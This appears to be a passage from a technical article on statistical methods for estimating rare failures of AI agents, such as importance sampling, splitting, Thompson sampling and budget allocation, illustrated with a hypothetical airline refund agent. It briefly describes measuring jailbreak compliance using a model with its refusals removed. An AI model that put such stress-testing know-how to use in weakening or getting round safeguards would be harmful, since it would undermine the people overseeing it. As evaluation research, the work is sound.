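Logit path extrapolation estimates the failure rate without weighting the runs. It also starts with a less safe version of the model, but blends that version's next-token scores with the original's. The tester measures the failure rate in blends where failures are common and extends the trend to the original model. For example, if blends containing 70%, 80% and 90% of the original fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the trend predicts 0.01% for the original.

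Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. The logarithm of the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share increased. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to pick out, from requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs. That is a more limited task than measuring a rate. The method also ranked the requests as well as plain sampling did, but ranking doesn't require accurate rate estimates.

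The estimate is not unbiased, because it assumes the line stays straight down to failure rates the tester has not measured. It also assumes the two models fail in similar ways. If the less safe airline agent fails only by issuing goodwill refunds, while the original fails mostly by accepting invented confirmation numbers, the trend will extrapolate the rate of goodwill refunds and miss most of the original's failures.

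### Scores learned from labelled failures

SCARCE also uses splitting, which in engineering usually relies on a hand-written score, such as the load on a beam, to define the steps. Wang and colleagues instead use a neural network to represent each example as a list of numbers, and score it by how close it lies to known failures. At each stage they keep the top-scoring tenth and use a random search to generate more examples above that group's lowest score.

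This assumes that failures and normal examples occupy different regions of the network's representation, and that the search explores each stage thoroughly. In the language-model tests, the high-scoring region $A$ didn't match the true failures exactly, so the researchers corrected its estimated probability:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(A) \times \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid A)}{P(A \mid \text{failure})}$$

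Both terms in the fraction come from labelled examples. If those examples are a random sample of the conversations of interest, the tester could estimate the failure rate by counting the failures among them. The correction is therefore most useful when it can be measured in one setting and reused in another. In a test with a different style of attack, however, reusing the old correction gave an estimate about 42% too low. Recalculating it with labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to about 3%.

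The estimate can be biased because the method sets its thresholds from the same samples it uses for the estimate. Wang and colleagues make an assumption about this bias and prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability of the steps the method has chosen. This limits overestimation, but there is no corresponding bound on underestimation, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

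In their main language-model test, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Jailbreaks, responses that break the model's safety rules, were also fairly common in the attack conversations, occurring in 5% to 25% of them. The researchers got a low overall rate by multiplying that figure by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as 1 in 1,000. The result shows that the method can handle a small number of attackers among many harmless users, but not that it can measure something a model does once in 100,000 attempts under the same conditions.

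A poor score is especially harmful here because it also helps define the event. With one unsuitable score, increasing the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 reduced the random variation, but the estimates stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value.

### Agents with tools

The main tests described above used a model's text or a chat conversation, and Yang and colleagues could check only events of at most 50 tokens. An airline agent writes thousands of tokens, and its run also depends on a customer and tools whose probabilities the tester may not know.

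For importance sampling, unknown probabilities are less of an obstacle than they seem. Let $a_t$ be the agent's output at step $t$ and $o_t$ the response from the customer or the tools. If the tester changes only the agent, the probabilities of the responses cancel:

$$w(r) = \prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t \mid h_t a_t)}{P'(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t \mid h_t a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t)}{P'(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

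But then the false claim still comes up in only 2% of runs. Even if the changed agent always gave in to it, each run would give only as much information as about ten ordinary runs, which is also the limit with unlimited continuations from the false claim.

To go further, the tester has to make the claim itself more common. If the simulated user is an open model, the tester can prompt it to lie, then weight each run by how likely the original prompt was to produce the same messages, relative to the lying prompt. These weights may vary widely, because the exact wording of a liar's message can be extremely unlikely under the original prompt. It may be easier to measure the claim's 2% frequency separately, from many short openings, and multiply it by the failure rate after the claim. For real customers, the claim's frequency has to come from records of real conversations.

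An outside tester who receives only text also can't compute the agent's own token probabilities, although a company can compute them for its own model. Steering and training require even deeper access. Logit path extrapolation doesn't multiply weights over a long run, and its developers suggest applying it to whole conversations, but the tester still needs both models' next-token scores.

Splitting looks more practical for agents with tools. It needs saved states that the tester can copy, but no token probabilities. Its weights depend only on the number of copies, however long the run is. It still needs a reasonable guide. The tester could also combine the two methods by using splitting to reach the false claim and a changed agent only for the next reply. The weight would then depend on perhaps a hundred tokens instead of 4,069.

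Mistakes by the success check matter more when runs have different weights. In the example where both the simulated user and the agent are changed, a wrong refund has a weight of 0.02, while a conversation without the false claim has a weight of $0.98/0.80$, or about 1.2. If the check wrongly marks one such conversation as a failure, that error counts as much as about 61 real wrong refunds. People should therefore read the failures with the largest weights first.

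The estimate can't be checked directly when failures are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary outputs, and the shortcut for single tokens doesn't work for an agent's wrong refund. A tester can try the method on a more common failure of the same agent and compare the estimate with the rate in ordinary runs. The average weight over all runs of the changed system should also be close to 1. A much lower average is a sign of unstable weights, but an average near 1 doesn't rule out a missed failure, since missing the goodwill refunds would change it by only 0.001.

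## How should a fixed budget be divided?

The best division depends on whether the goal is estimation or discovery, and the two can call for opposite treatment of the same scenario.

### How many continuations per prefix

With $k$ random prefixes and $m$ continuations from each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is $B/k + W/(km)$, where $B$ is the between-prefix variance and $W$ is the within-prefix variance. If only continuations used the budget, one per prefix would always be best. But each new prefix also uses some of the budget, because the agent and the simulated user have to generate the opening.

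Let $c_h$ be the cost of a prefix and $c_x$ the cost of a continuation. A budget $C$ then pays for $k = C/(c_h + m c_x)$ prefixes, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{(c_h + m c_x)(B + W/m)}{C}$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on $m$. One, $m c_x B$, grows with more continuations, and the other, $c_h W/m$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

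$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_h}{c_x} \times \frac{W}{B}}$$

In the airline example, with the cut just after the customer gives a reason, $W$ is 0.0018 and $B$ is 0.000196. If an opening uses as much of the budget as a continuation, $m^*$ is about 3. The table compares the variance with that of ordinary full runs for the same total budget.

| Continuations per prefix | Variance, full runs = 100 |
|---|---|
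| 1 (full runs) | 100 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 5 | 84 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 30 | 199 |
| 30 after a false insurance claim, 1 otherwise | 17 |

Running three continuations from every prefix reduces the variance by about 20%. Any number from two to five gives a similar result, but ten is slightly worse than not branching at all. Equal branching can never reduce the variance by more than the share of a full run's budget that the opening uses, which is half in this example.

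Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each area they visit. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) gives it as $\sqrt{(c_h/c_x)(1-r)/r}$, where $c_h$ is the cost of adding an area, $c_x$ is the cost of adding an interview, and $r$ is the correlation between people in the same area. In the eight countries studied, adding an area cost 10 to 52 times as much as adding an interview, and the correlation was between 0.023 and 0.084. The best number of women to interview per area was therefore 13 to 47, much larger than the number in the airline example.

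Branching usually helps less in agent tests, because openings use less of the budget and correlations can be higher. In Nakash and colleagues' branched airline runs, the shared prefix made up 35% of the tokens. If the budget is measured in tokens, $m^*$ in the example falls to about 2 and the saving to 9%. In Fu and colleagues' study of search agents, the correlation was 0.385 even at the first level of the tree. If an opening and a continuation use equal amounts of the budget, $m^*$ is then 1.3, so a tester who wanted an average success rate would hardly branch at all.

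The tester also needs rough values of $B$ and $W$ before choosing $m$. Aliaga and Ren take the correlation from earlier surveys, and a tester could use results from an earlier version of the agent. A small pilot is less reliable when the dangerous state is rare. A pilot of fifty openings has a 36% chance of containing no false claim, and it will then show no difference between prefixes.

### Continuing more often from the dangerous state

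The last row of the table shows a much larger gain. The tester runs 30 continuations from each opening with a false insurance claim and one from every other opening, then weights the results as in importance splitting. Only 2% of openings contain the claim, so the extra continuations raise the average effort per opening from 2 units to only 2.58. All of the within-prefix variance comes from those openings, so it falls from 0.0018 to 0.00006. For the same total effort, the total variance falls about sixfold.

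This calculation assumes that the tester flags every false claim and no honest customers. If the tester misses half of the false claims, the missed ones get one continuation each, with a large weight, and the variance falls only by a factor of about 1.5. False alarms reduce the gain less. If the tester flags nine honest customers for every false claim, the variance still falls by a factor of 2, or 2.8 if the tester reduces the 30 continuations to nine.

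It also assumes that the agent fails nowhere else. Suppose the agent makes an unrelated mistake in 0.2% of conversations without a false claim. The targeted continuations don't measure that mistake, so the variance of the overall failure rate falls by a factor of only about 1.4.

### More scenarios or more repeats

A tester choosing between adding scenarios and repeating existing ones faces the same trade-off, and the same variance formula applies with scenarios in place of prefixes. Mustahsan and colleagues note that when the total number of runs is fixed, only the number of scenarios affects the variance, so the tester should use as many as possible. In their example of 400 runs, 100 scenarios with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten scenarios with 40 runs each.

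The 68% reduction in standard error is based on a variance between scenarios five times the variance within them, a ratio Mustahsan and colleagues call typical. Their measured correlations, from 0.304 to 0.774, imply ratios of only about 0.4 to 3.4, but the standard error would still be 61% to 67% lower. By the same formula, 400 scenarios with one run each would reduce it further.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same result for variants of coding tasks that keep the original meaning. For a fixed number of runs, running the agent once on each new variant gives the most precise estimate. Variants help when a tester cannot easily write more scenarios, but they only show how the agent handles versions of the same tasks.

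These results are based only on the number of runs, but writing and checking a new scenario also takes work. The formula for $m^*$ can include that work as part of the effort each prefix requires. If preparing a scenario takes as much effort as 100 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is about 5 to 15, based on Mustahsan and colleagues' correlations. Once the tester has no more scenarios to add, only further repeats can reduce the variance.

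A tester who only wants to compare agents can sometimes use fewer scenarios. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public benchmark results to find the smallest share of tasks that would reliably support the same decisions. The share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left too many comparisons unresolved. However, a smaller set of scenarios can miss failures. If a severe failure can occur in only one scenario, a random quarter of the set omits that scenario 75% of the time.

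For a fixed set of scenarios, equal numbers of runs do not always give the most precise estimate either. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts from Neyman allocation, a classical result in which each task gets runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. If half of the scenarios never fail and the others fail half the time, a tester who knew this could halve the variance of the estimate by running only the scenarios that sometimes fail.

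In practice the standard deviations are unknown, so evaluators first run every task a few times and use the results to estimate them and allocate the remaining budget. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) notes that Neyman allocation should beat equal allocation if these estimates are precise enough, and examines whether that gain outweighs the drawbacks of an adaptive design.

Neyman allocation works poorly for rare failures. A scenario that fails in 0.2% of runs has a standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.5 for one that fails half the time, so it gets about one-eleventh as many runs. This is correct for average accuracy, because the rare failure contributes very little to it. But after five pilot runs, the rare-failure scenario will almost certainly have no failures and an estimated standard deviation of zero, so a tester who applied the rule literally would never run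 it again.

### Thompson sampling for discovery

In discovery, the tester wants to run scenarios that seem likely to fail, but has to try others to learn which ones those are. Thompson sampling, a standard method for this kind of problem, balances using existing knowledge against gathering new information (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, 2017).

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury apply it to agent tests as follows. The tester begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for each scenario. After $f_i$ failures and $s_i$ passes in scenario $i$, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution, which becomes narrower as results accumulate. Before each new run, a program draws one rate at random from every scenario's distribution and multiplies it by the scenario's severity score $I_i$, which runs from 1 to 5:

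$$\tilde\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+f_i,\; 1+s_i), \qquad \text{next scenario} = \arg\max_i\, I_i\,\tilde\theta_i$$

Suppose a scenario with severity 5 has passed all three of its runs, and another with severity 1 has failed all three. The program would choose the severe scenario about half the time, because that scenario's failure rate could still be substantial after three passes, and a failure there would count five times as much.

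A second version also uses facts known before any run, such as whether the scenario involves a payment or a policy constraint. After every run, the program refits a simple statistical model that predicts failure from these facts. For each scenario, the prediction counts as much as two extra runs.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the methods on 70 airline scenarios, 50 from τ-bench and 20 of their own. They had already recorded 824 runs, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. Each allocation method then chose scenarios one at a time and received a recorded result for each choice. The researchers repeated this 30 times, changing the order of the results each time.

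The score is the total severity of all failures found. The table shows it as a percentage of the score that an oracle could have achieved if it knew every recorded result in advance.

| Method | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest severity × observed rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
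| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario facts | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The simple rule that multiplies severity by the observed failure rate achieves most of the gain at 50 runs. It chooses the scenario with the highest product 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, and it treats untried scenarios as always failing. The scenario facts add a few points at budgets of 50 and 100 runs. Thompson sampling clearly outperforms the simple rule at 300 and 500 runs, probably because it explores less as evidence accumulates, while the simple rule keeps making 10% of its choices at random.

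The advantage over equal allocation shrinks as the budget grows. Thompson sampling with scenario facts scores 3.5 times as high as equal allocation at 50 runs but only 1.2 times as high at 700, when the methods have used most of the recorded results. All the results come from one agent in one domain. The 30 repetitions reuse the same runs, so the statistical tests show only that the differences don't depend on the order of the results.

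### Repeated failures of the same scenario

Failures were common in this experiment. The researchers' figures imply that equal allocation found about 22 failures in 50 runs, while Thompson sampling with scenario facts found about 44. A tester who treated the Thompson sampling result as a failure rate would report 88%, roughly twice the rate under equal allocation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend separate budgets for discovering failures and for making unbiased estimates.

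Their score counts every failure, including repeats of the same failure in the same scenario. The oracle's score of 250 at 50 runs means 50 failures with severity 5, which could come from a handful of scenarios. In the replay, each scenario had only 6 to 17 recorded runs, so every method eventually had to move on to another scenario. A live test has no such limit, so a tester could maximise the score by running the worst scenario for the whole budget.

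Wrong answer keys make this worse. A scenario with a wrong key may fail nearly every time, so an adaptive method will keep returning to it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used the 50 τ-bench airline scenarios unmodified, although other researchers have reported errors in 24 of them. The tester should read the first failure in each scenario before running that scenario again.

Scenarios that rarely fail can get too few runs to reveal the failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call the 24 scenarios that never failed in their recordings "trivial", and count the fall in the share of runs spent on them, from 34% to 2.8%, as an improvement. But 6 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 39%, and 17 rule out only those above 16%. The airline refund scenario, which fails in 0.2% of runs, would pass 6 to 17 runs without a failure 97% to 99% of the time, and so be labelled trivial. The researchers do warn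 that a scenario with few runs is unexamined, not verified as safe.

Thompson sampling would rarely return to a scenario with no observed failures. Suppose the agent has passed all 20 runs of one scenario and failed 10 of 20 runs of another with the same severity. The chance that Thompson sampling draws a higher failure rate for the first scenario is less than one in 10,000.

The priorities change if only the first failure in each scenario counts, as in DIVERT's count of failing scenarios. Run number $j$ of a scenario then adds something only if it fails and all earlier runs passed, which has probability

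$$q\,(1-q)^{j-1}$$

where $q$ is the scenario's failure rate. For a scenario that fails half the time, the tenth run has a probability of about 0.1% of producing the first failure. For one that fails in 0.2% of runs, the first run has a probability of 0.2%. Before testing begins, it is therefore better to plan one run of the rare-failure scenario than a tenth run of the common-failure one, if the failures are equally severe.

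One scenario can also contain several different failures. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies a search in which finding the same item again has no value. The original problem was to find as many dangerous faults in a power grid as possible with a limited number of simulations. The paper's method, Good-UCB, estimates the chance that the next draw from a source will reveal something new by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the number of draws from that source. It then adds a bonus for sources with few draws and chooses the source with the highest total.

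Suppose 20 continuations from one prefix produce ten wrong refunds, all from the same mistake, and 20 from another produce two failures of different kinds. The estimated chance of a new kind of failure is zero for the first prefix and 10% for the second. Thompson sampling would usually send the next run to the first prefix if the failures were equally severe, while Good-UCB would send it to the second.

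Applying Good-UCB to agents would require someone to decide which failures are the same. The bonus also needs tuning. With the constant from the proof, it would be about 2 in this example, twenty times the 10% estimate, and the tester would divide runs almost equally until the test became very large. Bubeck and colleagues tested the method only on other kinds of data, so its value for agent tests is still a conjecture.

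### Looking for mixed outcomes

A similar allocation problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns little. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore allocates runs to starting points and prefixes that are likely to produce both successes and failures.

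For a task with a predicted success rate $v$, the chance that $m$ full runs include both outcomes is

$$1 - v^m - (1-v)^m$$

TRACE chooses the number of runs for each task to maximize the sum of these chances within the budget. A task can receive no runs. A second stage allocates continuations to prefixes of the finished runs. If the original run passed and the predicted success rate from the prefix is $V$, the value of $k$ continuations is $1 - V^k$, the chance that at least one fails. If the original run failed, the value is the chance that at least one succeeds. A single predictor, trained on the results so far, estimates both $v$ and $V$.

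This worked well for training. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the share of tasks with mixed outcomes rose from 26.8% with ordinary sampling to 60.6%, and average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 71.1%. In a test on questions that require several searches, 1,024 starting runs with few continuations gave slightly better accuracy than 512 with many (50.6% against 50.3%) for the same expected budget. That small difference is consistent with the results on more scenarios versus more repeats.

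Unlike Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's score, TRACE's values level off as a task gets more runs. Eight runs of a task with a 50% success rate have a 99% chance of showing both success and failure, so further runs add almost nothing, and TRACE moves the budget to other tasks.

But a tester who copied this rule could easily neglect rare failures. If a scenario has a 99.8% success rate, eight runs have only a 1.6% chance of including both a success and a failure. With enough uncertain scenarios available, the rare-failure scenario would get no runs. The rule also ignores severity, so a mixture of correct and incorrect lookups counts as much as a mixture of correct and incorrect refunds.

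TRACE's second stage could still select the false insurance claim in a passing run, since eight continuations from there have a 57% chance of including a wrong refund. However, the agent must first reach the claim, and the predictor must correctly estimate the success rate after it as 90%. A predictor trained almost entirely on passes might estimate 99.8% and rank the claim alongside harmless prefixes. After failed runs, the rule also uses continuations to find a success, which is useful for training but not for discovering failures. These limitations do not make TRACE a worse training method.

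### An illustrative budget

The following division is an example with invented numbers, not a recommendation from any study. A tester has a budget equal to 1,000 full runs of the airline scenario and wants both an estimate of the overall failure rate and a chance of finding unexpected failures. An opening and a continuation each use half as much of the budget as a full run. The tester can recognise false insurance claims and copy saved states.

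| Part | Cost in full runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | 600 | 600 runs from the start, each with a state saved just after the customer gives a reason |
| Targeted continuations | 200 | 400 continuations, divided equally among the saved false claims |
| Reserve | 200 | 400 continuations from unexpected states, or 200 more fresh runs |

The fresh runs should contain about 12 false claims, so each claim gets about 33 extra continuations. The continuations should produce about 40 wrong refunds, compared with about one in the fresh runs. After weighting, the standard error of the overall failure rate is about 0.06 percentage points. Spending the entire budget on ordinary runs would give a standard error of 0.14 points, and reaching 0.06 that way would take about 4,800 runs.

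The fresh runs also cover the rest of the tree. They have a 95% chance of including at least one example of any other failure that occurs in 0.5% of runs, and a 45% chance if the failure occurs in 0.1% of runs. The success check may miss some of these failures, so the tester should also read some of the passing transcripts.

That reading may turn up states that nobody planned for, such as an agent offering travel credit or a lookup that returned an incomplete record. The reserve covers 40 continuations from each of ten such states. If the agent fails 10% of the time from one of them, 40 continuations have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails 2% of the time, the chance is 55%. The tester should keep these results out of the overall failure rate.

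Counting the kinds of situation that appear only once can help the tester choose the size of the reserve, though no formula here gives the right size. Suppose the tester sorts the 600 fresh runs by the kind of situation that arose and finds 30 kinds that appear exactly once. The estimate that Bubeck and colleagues use implies that about 5% (30/600) of further runs would bring a new kind of situation. Spending the reserve on 200 more fresh runs would reveal up to about ten new kinds.

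A tester with only one goal would divide the budget differently. For estimation alone, the tester could drop the reserve and use about 775 fresh runs, with 29 extra continuations from each false claim, but this would lower the standard error only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.057 points. For discovery alone, 182 full runs and 35 continuations give a 95% chance of seeing the wrong refund. This uses about as much of the budget as 200 full runs, which leaves the equivalent of 800 for other scenarios, changed customer messages and faulty tools.

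The plan should also change if the false claim rarely comes up. If a compliant simulated user makes it in 0.1% of runs, there is a 55% chance that none of the 600 fresh runs contains it, which would leave no point from which to start the targeted continuations. The tester can then write the claim into a saved conversation and measure how often the agent gives in.
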